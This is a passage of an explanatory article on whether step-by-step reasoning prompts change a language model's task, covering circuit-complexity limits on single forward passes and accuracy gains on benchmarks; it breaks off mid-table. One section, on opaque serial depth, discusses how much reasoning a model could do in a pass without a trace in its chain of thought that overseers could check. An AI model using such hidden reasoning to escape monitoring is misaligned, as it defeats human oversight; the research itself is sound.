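# Whether step-by-step reasoning prompts change the task a language model performs

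## The prompts and what it means to change a task

A step-by-step reasoning prompt leads a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The best-known example is "Let's think step by step". Other prompts show the model a few solved problems with the working included, or tell it to make a plan first. Researchers introduced the main versions between 2021 and 2023 and reported large gains in accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems. They still disagree about why. The prompt may give the model a different and easier task. Or the task may stay the same, and the model may get more room to do it, draw on a skill it already had, or just add steps to an answer it would have given anyway.

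Part of the disagreement comes from the word "task", which can mean at least four things here. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know a little about how a model produces text and what the prompts contain.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the token "all" has a high probability.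 Once "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" may come next.

The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. A question works as a prompt because answers often follow questions in the training text. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is a probable word after that.

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, in which the input goes once through a fixed number of layers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this partly explains why the models of the time failed at long addition. A model that had to give the sum at once could not use more computation on a hard sum than on an easy one before it produced any output. If the model writes other tokens first, each one adds a forward pass that can read everything written so far.

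Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the process into one line:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Here S_0 is the user's input, S_k is the text after the model has added k tokens, M is one run of the model including the choice of a token, and ⊕ means "append". Nothing except the text carries over from one run to the next. (Real systems do keep a cache of earlier internal results, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens. It saves time and adds no information.)

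Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. Anyone in that position would write down intermediate results, but they might also do several calculations mentally and write only the outcome, or use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The words on the board can therefore be essential to solving the problem but still be a poor record of how the person solved it. Levy and colleagues think readers should view a model's written steps the same way.

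A longer input also gives each pass slightly more capacity, since the model processes more positions in parallel. Levy and colleagues point out that this increase is the same for every token, regardless of its content.

### One problem, four prompts

In the example problem, a train has 4 carriages with 18 seats each, passengers occupy 27 seats, and the question is how many seats are free. The train has 4 × 18 = 72 seats, so 72 − 27 = 45 are free. The table shows this problem in four prompts, with continuations made up for illustration.

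| Prompt | What accompanies the question | Possible continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The words "The answer is" | 45. |
| Few-shot with worked steps | A solved problem, with its working, before the question | Each carriage has 18 seats, so 4 carriages have 72. 72 − 27 = 45. The answer is 45. |
| Step-by-step request | "Let's think step by step." | There are 4 × 18 = 72 seats in all. Passengers occupy 27 of them. 72 − 27 = 45 seats are free. |
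| Plan request | A sentence that asks for a plan and then for its execution | Plan: find the total number of seats, then subtract the occupied ones. Total: 72. Free: 72 − 27 = 45. |

It can be hard to get a model to answer directly. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ended their comparison prompt with "The answer is", so that a number was the natural next thing to write. Evaluators can instead tell the model to give only the final answer, but it may still write out its working. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, print one model's responses to a question about dividing 10 by 2/3. When the model was told to give only the answer, it first explained that one multiplies by the reciprocal, and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. When the evaluators wrote the opening of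 the answer for it and allowed at most 16 more tokens, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which was wrong. When it was asked to think step by step, it wrote 218 tokens and got 3/2. Ariel and colleagues call accuracy under the plain instruction the requested baseline, and accuracy with the supplied opening and token limit the forced baseline.

Having models show their working predates the prompts. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums with the schoolbook method written out between the problem and the answer. For 29 + 57, the working was 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, carry 0. They called this working a scratchpad. At test time the model received only the sum and had to write both the working and the result. For polynomials and short programs, they also tried the method without training, using a few examples in the prompt.

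A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), separates scratchpads from later methods on the grounds that a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, whereas the later methods list them in passing. There is little mechanical difference, since in both cases every written token stays in the input and the model can read it on every later pass. The firmer difference is that most scratchpad models learned the format in training.

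Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought, to the solved examples in the prompt. Each example consists of a question, a chain of thought and an answer. In their illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary few-shot prompt (one with a few solved examples) would follow this question with "The answer is 11". Theirs first gives the steps: Roger started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The question for the model to answer comes after the examples, with its answer left blank. The prompt contains no instruction to reason; the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for all their arithmetic test sets except a multiple-choice one, which had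 four of its own.

Prompting of this kind does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it changes only the context and the activations, which are the values the network computes during a pass. There is a separate dispute over whether worked examples can teach a model anything under those conditions or only direct it to an ability it already has.

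Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples, an approach called zero-shot prompting. Their template has a slot for the question, marked "Q:", and one for the answer, marked "A:". They put "Let's think step by step" in the answer slot, so the model continued it as the opening words of the answer rather than receiving it as an instruction from the user.

The method also needs a second call to the model. Worked examples show the model how an answer should end, but the trigger sentence alone does not, so the output may end without a clear answer. Kojima and colleagues therefore fed the question, the trigger sentence and the model's working back in, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". For multiple-choice questions, they added "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" instead. They then took the first item of the right form as the answer, so "probably 375 and 376" counted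 as 375. They called the trigger sentence "task-agnostic" because they used the same one for arithmetic, coin flips, dates and shuffled objects.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* that GPT-3, when given Kojima's sentence, sometimes left a necessary step out of its working. They kept the template and the second call and changed only the trigger, which became "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." A longer variant also tells the model to extract the relevant variables with their numbers and to take care over intermediate results. Because the new trigger still contains the words "step by step", comparing it with Kojima's tests the effect of adding a request for a plan, but not of replacing the request for steps with one. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, accordingly describes the new prompt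 as an improved version of Kojima's.

All these prompts date from a time when models mostly answered briefly unless the prompt led them to do otherwise. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Some other models still have a setting, separate from the prompt, that turns reasoning off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compared six models with their built-in thinking on, with it off, and with it off but an ordinary step-by-step instruction added. The instruction could bring back visible reasoning even with built-in thinking off.

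### The probability of an answer reached through steps

The difference between answering directly and answering after written steps has a compact form:

p(a | x, s) = Σ_r p(r | x, s) · p(a | x, s, r)

The symbol a stands for an answer, x for the question, s for the words that request steps, and r for one chain of written steps. The bar means "given". So p(r | x, s) is the probability that the model writes the chain r given the question and the request, and p(a | x, s, r) is the probability that it then gives the answer a, with that chain as part of its input. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for every chain the model could write, and Σ_r adds up the products. A direct answer has no chain to sum over, so its probability is p(a | x, d), where d stands for the words that request the answer alone.

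To illustrate the sum with invented figures, suppose that in 80 per cent of cases the model writes a sound chain for the train problem, one that passes through 72, and then answers 45 with probability 0.95. In the other 20 per cent it makes an error in the chain and answers 45 with probability 0.05. The total probability of answering 45 is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. The direct probability might be 0.40, and we could not deduce anything about 0.77 from it.

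The formula follows from the rules of probability for any model that writes r before a. It doesn't explain why steps help, but researchers who train models have found it useful because it holds for any such model. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses the same sum. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, state it in almost this form and explicitly distinguish it from the "non-thinking" probability. These researchers wanted to make correct answers more likely by favouring the chains that lead to them.

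The formula shows where a gain could come from. The request s is worded differently from d, and that might matter before the model has written a single step. The presence of a chain might matter, whatever it contains, or its content might matter. In the limiting case where p(a | x, s, r) is the same for every r, the chains would drop out of the sum and the answer would not depend on them.

Kojima and Wang and their colleagues used greedy decoding, which builds a single chain by choosing the most likely token at each point, so their accuracy figures describe that chain and not the sum over all possible chains. The direct prompt also involves such a sum when a model ignores the request for a bare answer, because the model then writes some r after d too. Only the forced baseline comes close to removing this sum.

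### Four meanings of "the task"

In machine learning, the word "task" has a fairly settled use. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, observed that a general system must be able to do different things with the same input, such as translate a passage or answer a question about it. They wrote this as p(output | input, task), and added that language can name the task, as in the sequence "translate to french, english text, french text". But a language model receives one string of tokens, and nothing in it separates the input from the task, so the notation does not determine whether "Let's think step by step" is part of the input or part of the task.

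"The task" can mean the question together with its correct answer. In this sense all four prompts set the same task, since the correct answer is 45 each time. Reading a prompt is usually enough to tell whether it changes the question by altering a number, a condition or the quantity wanted. Experiments can help when a question is ambiguous. If asking for a plan led models to interpret "free" seats as seats that cost nothing, answers that fit that interpretation would be more common with that prompt than with the others. Some prompting methods do change the question for part of the procedure. Least-to-most prompting, which *The Prompt Report* also describes, first asks the model to break the problem into sub-problems without solving them, so 45 would be a wrong answer to that first request.

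"Task" can also mean the text that the model has to produce. The prompts clearly differ in this sense, since "45" is a complete reply to a request for a bare answer but an incomplete reply to a request for a plan, even if the number is right. Nye and colleagues used this meaning when they said that they modified the "task design" and left the model alone. The relevant evidence comes from comparing outputs. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) measured how much a model's text repeats key words from the prompt and the question. It found that models take structural words such as "time" and "action" from the prompt and content such as numbers from the question. This is good evidence that prompts shape the text, but it doesn't show whether that shape raises accuracy. Testing that would require keeping the layout of the steps while corrupting their content.

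Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, think the phrase changes little besides the shape of the output. They call it a "structural constraint" under which the model imitates the form of reasoning in its training data. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. They also note that each written step becomes part of the context for the next step and for the answer. This weakens their claim, because the constraint then changes what the model computes from as well as the form of its output.

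Writing out steps changes the computation available for producing the answer. With a direct answer, the model has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction in one pass through its layers before it writes "45". With steps, one pass can write "72", and a later pass can read it and only subtract. This increases the serial depth, which is the number of operations that can happen one after another when each needs the result of the one before. The extra depth may make no difference for a sum this small, but it could determine whether the model can answer a problem with fifty dependent steps at all. Wei and colleagues listed it as one attraction of their method that problems needing more steps can receive more computation. Proofs about what a network of fixed depth can compute bear directly on this, as do experiments that alter the steps. One can replace the steps with filler tokens such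 as dots, which add passes without recording any results, or change the written 72 to 82 and see whether the answer moves to 55.

Finally, "the task" can mean the learned behaviour that the prompt selects. A trained model could continue the train question with a guess, a worked solution, a second question or a joke, and the prompt changes how likely each one is. Kojima and colleagues took their results as a hint that the models have "untapped" abilities. Shao and Cheng say that the phrase primes the model to reproduce multi-step explanations from its training data. In both accounts, the prompt draws out something the model learned in training, but they disagree about whether to call it reasoning. Shao and Cheng set a demanding standard for reasoning, which includes success on problems whose structure differs from anything in training. They predict that a model which adds correctly in ordinary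 numerals would fail in a radically unfamiliar symbol system. That prediction concerns the quality of the behaviour. Evidence that the prompt merely selects the behaviour would come from seeing it without the phrase, either in models that nobody asked for steps or in models whose activations researchers have altered directly, as in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026).

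Someone who says that a plan request leaves the task unchanged may mean that the answer is still 45. A critic may reply that the task has changed because the model now has to write a plan, or because it gets sixty more forward passes before it gives a number. Both can be right, and they disagree about the facts only if they mean the same thing by changing the task. Even then, a simple accuracy comparison may not settle the question, because a request for steps usually changes the text, the computation and the selected behaviour together. To learn which of them produced a gain, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant.

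## Mathematical results on answering with and without written steps

Theorists can isolate how written steps affect computation. They fix a question and its correct answer, then work out whether a network of a given design could compute the answer in a single forward pass, and whether it could after writing intermediate tokens. For some problems, written steps supply computation that a single pass lacks. But most of these results depend on an unproved assumption, and they apply more to very long inputs than to everyday questions.

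### Why a single pass has a fixed depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends all the lists through its layers together. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from each position and the positions before it, and the layer then processes the result. A longer input adds positions but no layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as a token.

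Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the basic argument in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. For each part of a layer, one can build a small circuit that does the same calculation, and then join these circuits together. Each layer adds a limited depth and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has the same depth however long the input is.

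The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC0. TC0 circuits have a fixed depth, and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). Each gate can take any number of inputs. The circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so let a circuit count in a single stage. TC0 circuits can add up n numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

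P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with n. P contains all of TC0, and most researchers believe that it contains much more, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two are equal as an open question. Theorems about what a single pass cannot do therefore usually assume that some larger class differs from TC0.

The match with TC0 also assumes that the network stores its numbers with slightly more bits as the input gets longer, enough to count positions. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that a fixed number of bits is more realistic, since real models use 16 or 32. They proved that a single pass then falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. No AC0 circuit can compute whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains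 an odd number of 1s.

### Rearranging five objects

In the standard example of a problem that seems to need many successive steps, five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of moves rearranges them. The task is to find their final order, which is easy to do by hand.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| The object in first place goes to third; those in second and third move up | B C A D E |
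| The object in third place goes to fifth; those in fourth and fifth move up | B C D E A |
| First and second swap; third and fourth swap | C B E D A |
| First goes to fifth, fifth to third, third to first | E B A D C |

Anyone who writes down the order after each move needs only the latest order and the next move to continue. There are 120 possible orders, so each step is a lookup in a table of fixed size. A model can do each lookup in a single pass, even if the list has a million moves.

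A network that writes nothing down has to combine the moves internally. It could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take three rounds for eight moves and ten for a thousand. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the depth of a single pass is fixed.

Some similar problems have a shortcut. If each move turned a dial by some number of clicks, only the total would matter, and a TC0 circuit can compute a total at a fixed depth. The result of several rearrangements also depends on the sequence of the moves. Swapping the first two moves in the table would make the order after them B D A E C instead of B C D E A.

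Combining in pairs puts the problem in a class called NC1, whose circuits grow in depth with the logarithm of n. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the rearrangement problem is as hard as any problem in NC1 by showing how to translate every other problem in the class into a list of rearrangements. A fixed-depth circuit for five objects would therefore make TC0 and NC1 equal, which most complexity theorists think is false.

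Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this rearrangement problem in three ways. One group learned to give only the final answer, another learned to write the order after each move, and a third received those intermediate orders as training targets but could not write them out and read them back. They included the third group to check whether written steps help only by giving the model more to learn from. Accuracy without written steps stayed mostly around 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers, and only the models that wrote the orders out solved the problem well. The benefit therefore came from having the intermediate orders in the input, and not just from the extra training targets. On addition modulo 7, where a shortcut exists, the third group did well on lists of moderate length even with few layers.

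### How many steps are enough

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before it answers.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most those that need very little working memory (a class called L) |
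| About n | All those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including five-object rearrangements |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |

Under Li and colleagues' assumptions about how the network rounds numbers, a logarithmic chain stays within TC0, even though it would give an input of a million tokens about twenty steps. They explain this by counting the possible chains. If each of the twenty tokens is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million. A circuit can process all of them at the same time, find the one the model would have written, and read off its answer, which makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

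For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up the recorded movements, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote there. A chain of t tokens can therefore carry out t steps of computation. This means about n² tokens are enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way roads, which a single pass cannot do on long inputs under standard assumptions.

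Li and colleagues used circuits instead. In their construction, each written token is the output of one gate, so a model that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, whatever its depth. Each pass reads the outputs of earlier gates from the text, so it only has to compute one new gate.

Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal needed an idealised form of attention and a small change to how standard transformers rescale their numbers. Li and colleagues stored the description of the circuit in the numbers that mark each token's position, and allowed a different network for each input length. Training on ordinary text would probably not produce either design.

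### The ceiling of a task

The results so far are about solving a problem on every possible input. A model without a chain might fail on a few strange inputs and still get 99 per cent right. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore studied average accuracy and asked what an already trained model can do when it loses the content of its chain.

They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

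shallow_n(d, s) = max over C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)]

Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, and C ranges over TC0-type circuits with depth at most d and size at most n^s. One has to fix d and s first, because otherwise a huge circuit could contain a list of all the answers for any input length, and the ceiling would always be 1.

A model that runs a fixed number of passes is still a shallow circuit, since joining five shallow circuits end to end gives another shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. He and colleagues use this fact to sort tasks by how serial they are. Their examples involve the "even" rearrangements, which are the 60 out of 120 that an even number of swaps can produce. Mathematicians call this group A5 and the full set of 120 S5. All the moves in the table of rearrangements above are even.

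| Degree | Condition | Example | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serial | A shallow circuit solves every input | Adding hours on a 60-hour clock | 1 |
| Inherently serial | No shallow circuit solves every input | A5, when nearly all lists contain at most three moves that change anything | Approaches 1 |
| Average-case serial | The ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed amount | S5 with random moves | 1/60 (guessing gives 1/120) |
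| Maximally serial | The ceiling is no better than guessing | A5 with random moves | 1/60 (guessing gives 1/60) |

The ceiling for S5 is twice the guessing rate because a circuit can use a partial shortcut. It can count the odd moves to determine whether the final order is even or odd, which leaves 60 of the 120 possible orders to guess from. A5 contains only even moves, so the shortcut doesn't help there.

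He and colleagues then prove three theorems, which hold for any transformer of the standard kind regardless of how it was trained.

**Necessity.** If the experimenter replaces the chain with text that does not depend on the chain's contents, such as filler tokens or the question repeated, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. Even if the model ran a thousand passes to write the chain, none of them can affect the answer once the chain is replaced. The answer therefore has the same probabilities as it would under a procedure that produces the replacement text and then runs one pass. That procedure is a shallow circuit, so the ceiling applies.

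**Depth.** No shallow procedure can write chains that closely resemble those of a model whose accuracy is above the ceiling. Suppose a shallow procedure writes chains from the question alone, and let η be the average distance between its chains and the model's, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. Replacing the model's chain with the procedure's lowers the model's accuracy by at most η. The procedure's chain does not depend on the model's original chain, so by Necessity the model's accuracy with it is at most the ceiling. Therefore η is at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always gets A5 right, η must be at least about 59/60.

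**Locality.** Once the chain is written, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the final pass that produces the model's answer is itself such a circuit. Any work that needs many successive steps must therefore have happened while the model was writing the chain.

These results don't require the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning accurately. They also don't imply that every drop in accuracy after an edit reveals something about the chain. Two transformers constructed by He and colleagues write identical chains and always answer correctly. When the chain's tokens are shuffled, one still answers perfectly, but the other's accuracy drops almost to chance because its final pass ignores any chain that is out of order, even though the answer can be recovered from the shuffled tokens in both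 cases.

### The unproved assumption

The ceiling of 1/60 for A5 depends on the unproven conjecture that NC1 is not contained in TC0. He and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, in which every shallow circuit design fails at all sufficiently large input lengths. The usual version requires failure only at infinitely many lengths, so it would guarantee their bound only at infinitely many lengths.

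The conjecture is only that a shallow circuit must get some lists of moves wrong. To show that it does no better than guessing on random lists, He and colleagues disguise any given list as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring moves they insert a random move and its reverse, which cancel out. They also add a random move at each end, then merge each original move with its new neighbours. The result looks like a completely random list, but anyone who knows the random moves at the two ends can work back to the original answer. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguised copies of any list and combine the results to get the right answer every time, which would contradict the conjecture.

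In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a famous result in the same field, VP ≠ VNP. The proof does not settle this conjecture. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the result concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, whereas the limit for A5 depends on the depth of circuits made of logic gates.

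One version of He and colleagues' theorems needs no unproved assumption. It applies to transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, and it uses parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) instead of rearrangements. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits do hardly better than guessing at parity on long random strings. At practical lengths, though, small transformers can compute parity without a chain. In 15 of 18 training runs, on strings of 8 to 256 digits, He and colleagues' models got at least 99.7 per cent right in a single pass.

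### Tests on small transformers

To check the predictions, He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers from scratch on lists of moves. Models that learned to write the order after every move reached an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, compared with 0.0167 for guessing.

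Other models had to answer in one pass. During training, they received the correct running result at every position, so they did not lack information about the method. A two-layer model could follow about 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. These figures are good evidence that depth limits what one pass can do, but the limit isn't always tight, since eight layers can handle many more than eight moves.

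Some of the other results reflect how the models were trained more than what a model could compute. The same group of experiments included two collections of 60 elements for which a shallow circuit can find every answer, so a model could in principle reach an accuracy of 1 without a chain. Models that had learned to rely on a chain still fell to guessing on both when they had to answer without it. On one of the two, models trained to answer in a single pass got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128 moves. They had learned to narrow the answer down to four candidates by counting, but not the circuit that would have identified the right one.

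Four-layer models also failed if their chain skipped moves. When they were trained to write only every second order, or fewer, they did no better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input. A four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in one pass when it gets enough guidance in training, so it should easily have been able to combine two. The models probably failed because the skipped steps were hard to learn.

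He and colleagues also erased and shuffled the chains of thought of large open reasoning models, but nobody knows the ceilings of the mathematics tests they used, so those results must be interpreted differently.

### How much fits into one pass of a real model

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind quantify how much computation a model of fixed depth can do in one pass. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without leaving a trace in its chain of thought, where a human or another program could check it.

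They count operations that take at most two numbers, such as an addition. Adding four numbers therefore takes two rounds, and adding T numbers takes about log₂ T. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, they get an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the input and output. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, so the depth is not strictly constant by this measure but hardly changes.

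A single pass can therefore contain thousands of successive operations. Most of them are internal arithmetic of the layers, so the model could not necessarily do 11,000 steps of useful reasoning. The figure is also an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. But it makes clear that the theorems do not show that a two-step problem, such as the one about free train seats, needs a written chain.

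Opaque serial depth depends on the model's design. If a model passes internal numbers between steps instead of writing tokens, and nobody can interpret those numbers, the depth grows with the number of steps. If the model has a permanent memory that nobody can read, the depth has no limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition offers no formal test for what counts as readable, so someone has to judge it.

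### How short a chain can be

If written steps supply missing computation, one would expect some problems to need a minimum number of them. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, proved such minimums for three problems:

- deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s;
- deciding whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number;
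- deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network.

Each needs a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input, or for the network to the number of connections.

Their proof uses a different simplified description of a transformer. Wherever the input is split in two, only a short summary of the first part and a few individual tokens can reach the second part while the model produces one token. If the chain is too short, there are two inputs with different correct answers that the model cannot distinguish at any step. It will write the same chain for both and get one of them wrong.

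This account conflicts with the one based on TC0. Comparing the numbers of 1s and 0s takes a single majority gate, so under the usual assumptions about precision a transformer can do it in one pass. Tomlinson and colleagues instead assume that real models cannot keep an exact count across a long input. Whether a problem needs written steps therefore depends partly on which idealisation one accepts. In their experiments, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on these problems grew roughly in line with input length, and limiting models to too few tokens substantially lowered their accuracy. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that the steps are needed, because a model could also write long chains when it doesn't need them.

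Some hard problems can be solved with a chain shorter than the input. Following a series of pointers, where each entry names the next one to look at, requires a chain only as long as the series. For A5, He and colleagues conjecture that the chain must grow at least as fast as n/log n. Their Depth theorem shows only that the number of dependent steps has to keep growing.

### Steps as a way to connect separate facts

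In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman offered an explanation based on training data rather than depth. A text usually discusses closely related things, so a model's training data may include many texts that connect A with B, and many that connect B with C, but none that mention A and C together. The model then has no direct examples to use when asked about C given A. If it writes down B first, it can use two connections that are common in its training data.

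To take an invented example, suppose a model has read about altitude and snow, and about snow and road closures, but never about altitude and road closures. It has learned that a high village has snow with probability 0.9, and that roads close with probability 0.8 if there is snow and 0.1 if there is not. If altitude affects the roads only through snow, the probability of a closure in a high village is

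0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that answers directly might use the overall rate of road closures, say 0.3. The calculation uses the formula for answers reached through steps, summing over two possible chains, "snow" and "no snow".

Prystawski, Li and Goodman proved that going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than estimating directly in a simple case where the variables form a chain and only neighbours appear together in the training data. They then trained language models on artificial data with known probabilities. Intermediate steps helped only when the training examples grouped variables that directly influence each other.

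A transformer has enough layers to do two multiplications and an addition in a single pass, so this account can explain why steps help on problems that are not serial. It does not explain the rearrangement results, in which the single-pass models had as many random examples as they needed and the correct running result at every position. The two explanations are compatible, and a real problem may involve both.

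### What changes and what stays the same

In all these results, the correct answer is the same with and without steps. Li and colleagues define a problem as a rule that assigns an answer to each input, and they require the transformer to give that answer regardless of how many intermediate tokens it writes, if any. Because the question is assumed to stay fixed, the theorems are evidence that steps can change the computation but cannot be evidence that steps change the question.

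Tomlinson and colleagues distinguish the original problem, p, from a step-by-step problem, p′, which is to produce the next token given the input and everything written so far. In the example with five objects, p is to find the final order, and p′ is to find the order after the next move. A model with a chain solves p by repeatedly solving p′. Each instance of p′ is easy, so the claim that the prompt gives the model an easier task is true of p′ but not of p.

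The Necessity theorem also applies to the wording of prompts. If "Let's think step by step" is added to a question but the model must answer immediately, it still has only one pass. If the conjecture holds, no wording could raise the accuracy of that answer above guessing on long lists of random moves in A5. Any gain from the phrase would have to come through the content of the steps the model then writes.

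How long the inputs must be is a serious weakness. The theorems hold for "sufficiently large" n, and usually nobody knows how large that is. One result does give a figure. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved without any unproved assumption that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in succession in a single pass if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention units per layer, d is the size of each, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the prompt. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, worked out what this means for real models. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and H · d · p is 57,344. The prompt would have to be about 10^(10^34.4) tokens long before the theorem guaranteed failure. A prompt with one token for every atom in the observable universe would have only about 10^80. Kurtulush accordingly treats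 the theorem as a motivation for testing whether problems with more successive steps gain more from a chain, and not as a prediction about any benchmark.

The limits on a single pass hold for all weights and all prompts, so neither better training nor better wording can remove them. The results about chains show only that some weights would make good use of the extra steps, not that training finds those weights or that a particular prompt leads a trained model to write steps that help. A model with enough tokens to follow a thousand moves could use them all to restate the question, and its final pass would then have the same problem to solve as before.

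## Accuracy with and without a request for steps

Researchers usually test whether a prompt leads a trained model to write helpful steps by giving the model the same questions with and without a request for steps and comparing its accuracy. The gain is the difference in percentage points. Gains have been large on mathematics and logic, small on most other subjects and negative on a few tasks. They also depend on the baseline, so one model can gain 68 points or 2 on the same test.

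### The first results

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested their worked examples on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9 per cent of the problems when its prompt included eight examples that gave only the answers. It solved 56.9 per cent when the examples also showed the working. On problems that needed a single operation, accuracy rose very slightly or fell. Models well below 100 billion parameters didn't benefit, and tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

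Kojima and colleagues got gains similar to PaLM's without giving the model any examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. The phrase made little difference on two sets of easier arithmetic problems, and it lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

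In one of the paper's tests, the apparent gain depended heavily on the baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent with one wording of the request for an answer. With the plain wording "The answer is", the model got 54.3 per cent right without the phrase and 52.3 per cent with it. Guessing would get about half right, so the 12.7 per cent score probably means that the model often failed to give a usable yes or no.

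Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 openings on MultiArith, including their own phrase. The table gives a selection.

| Opening words of the answer | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Encourages reasoning | 78.7 |
| First, | Encourages reasoning | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Encourages reasoning | 74.5 |
| Let's think | Encourages reasoning | 57.5 |
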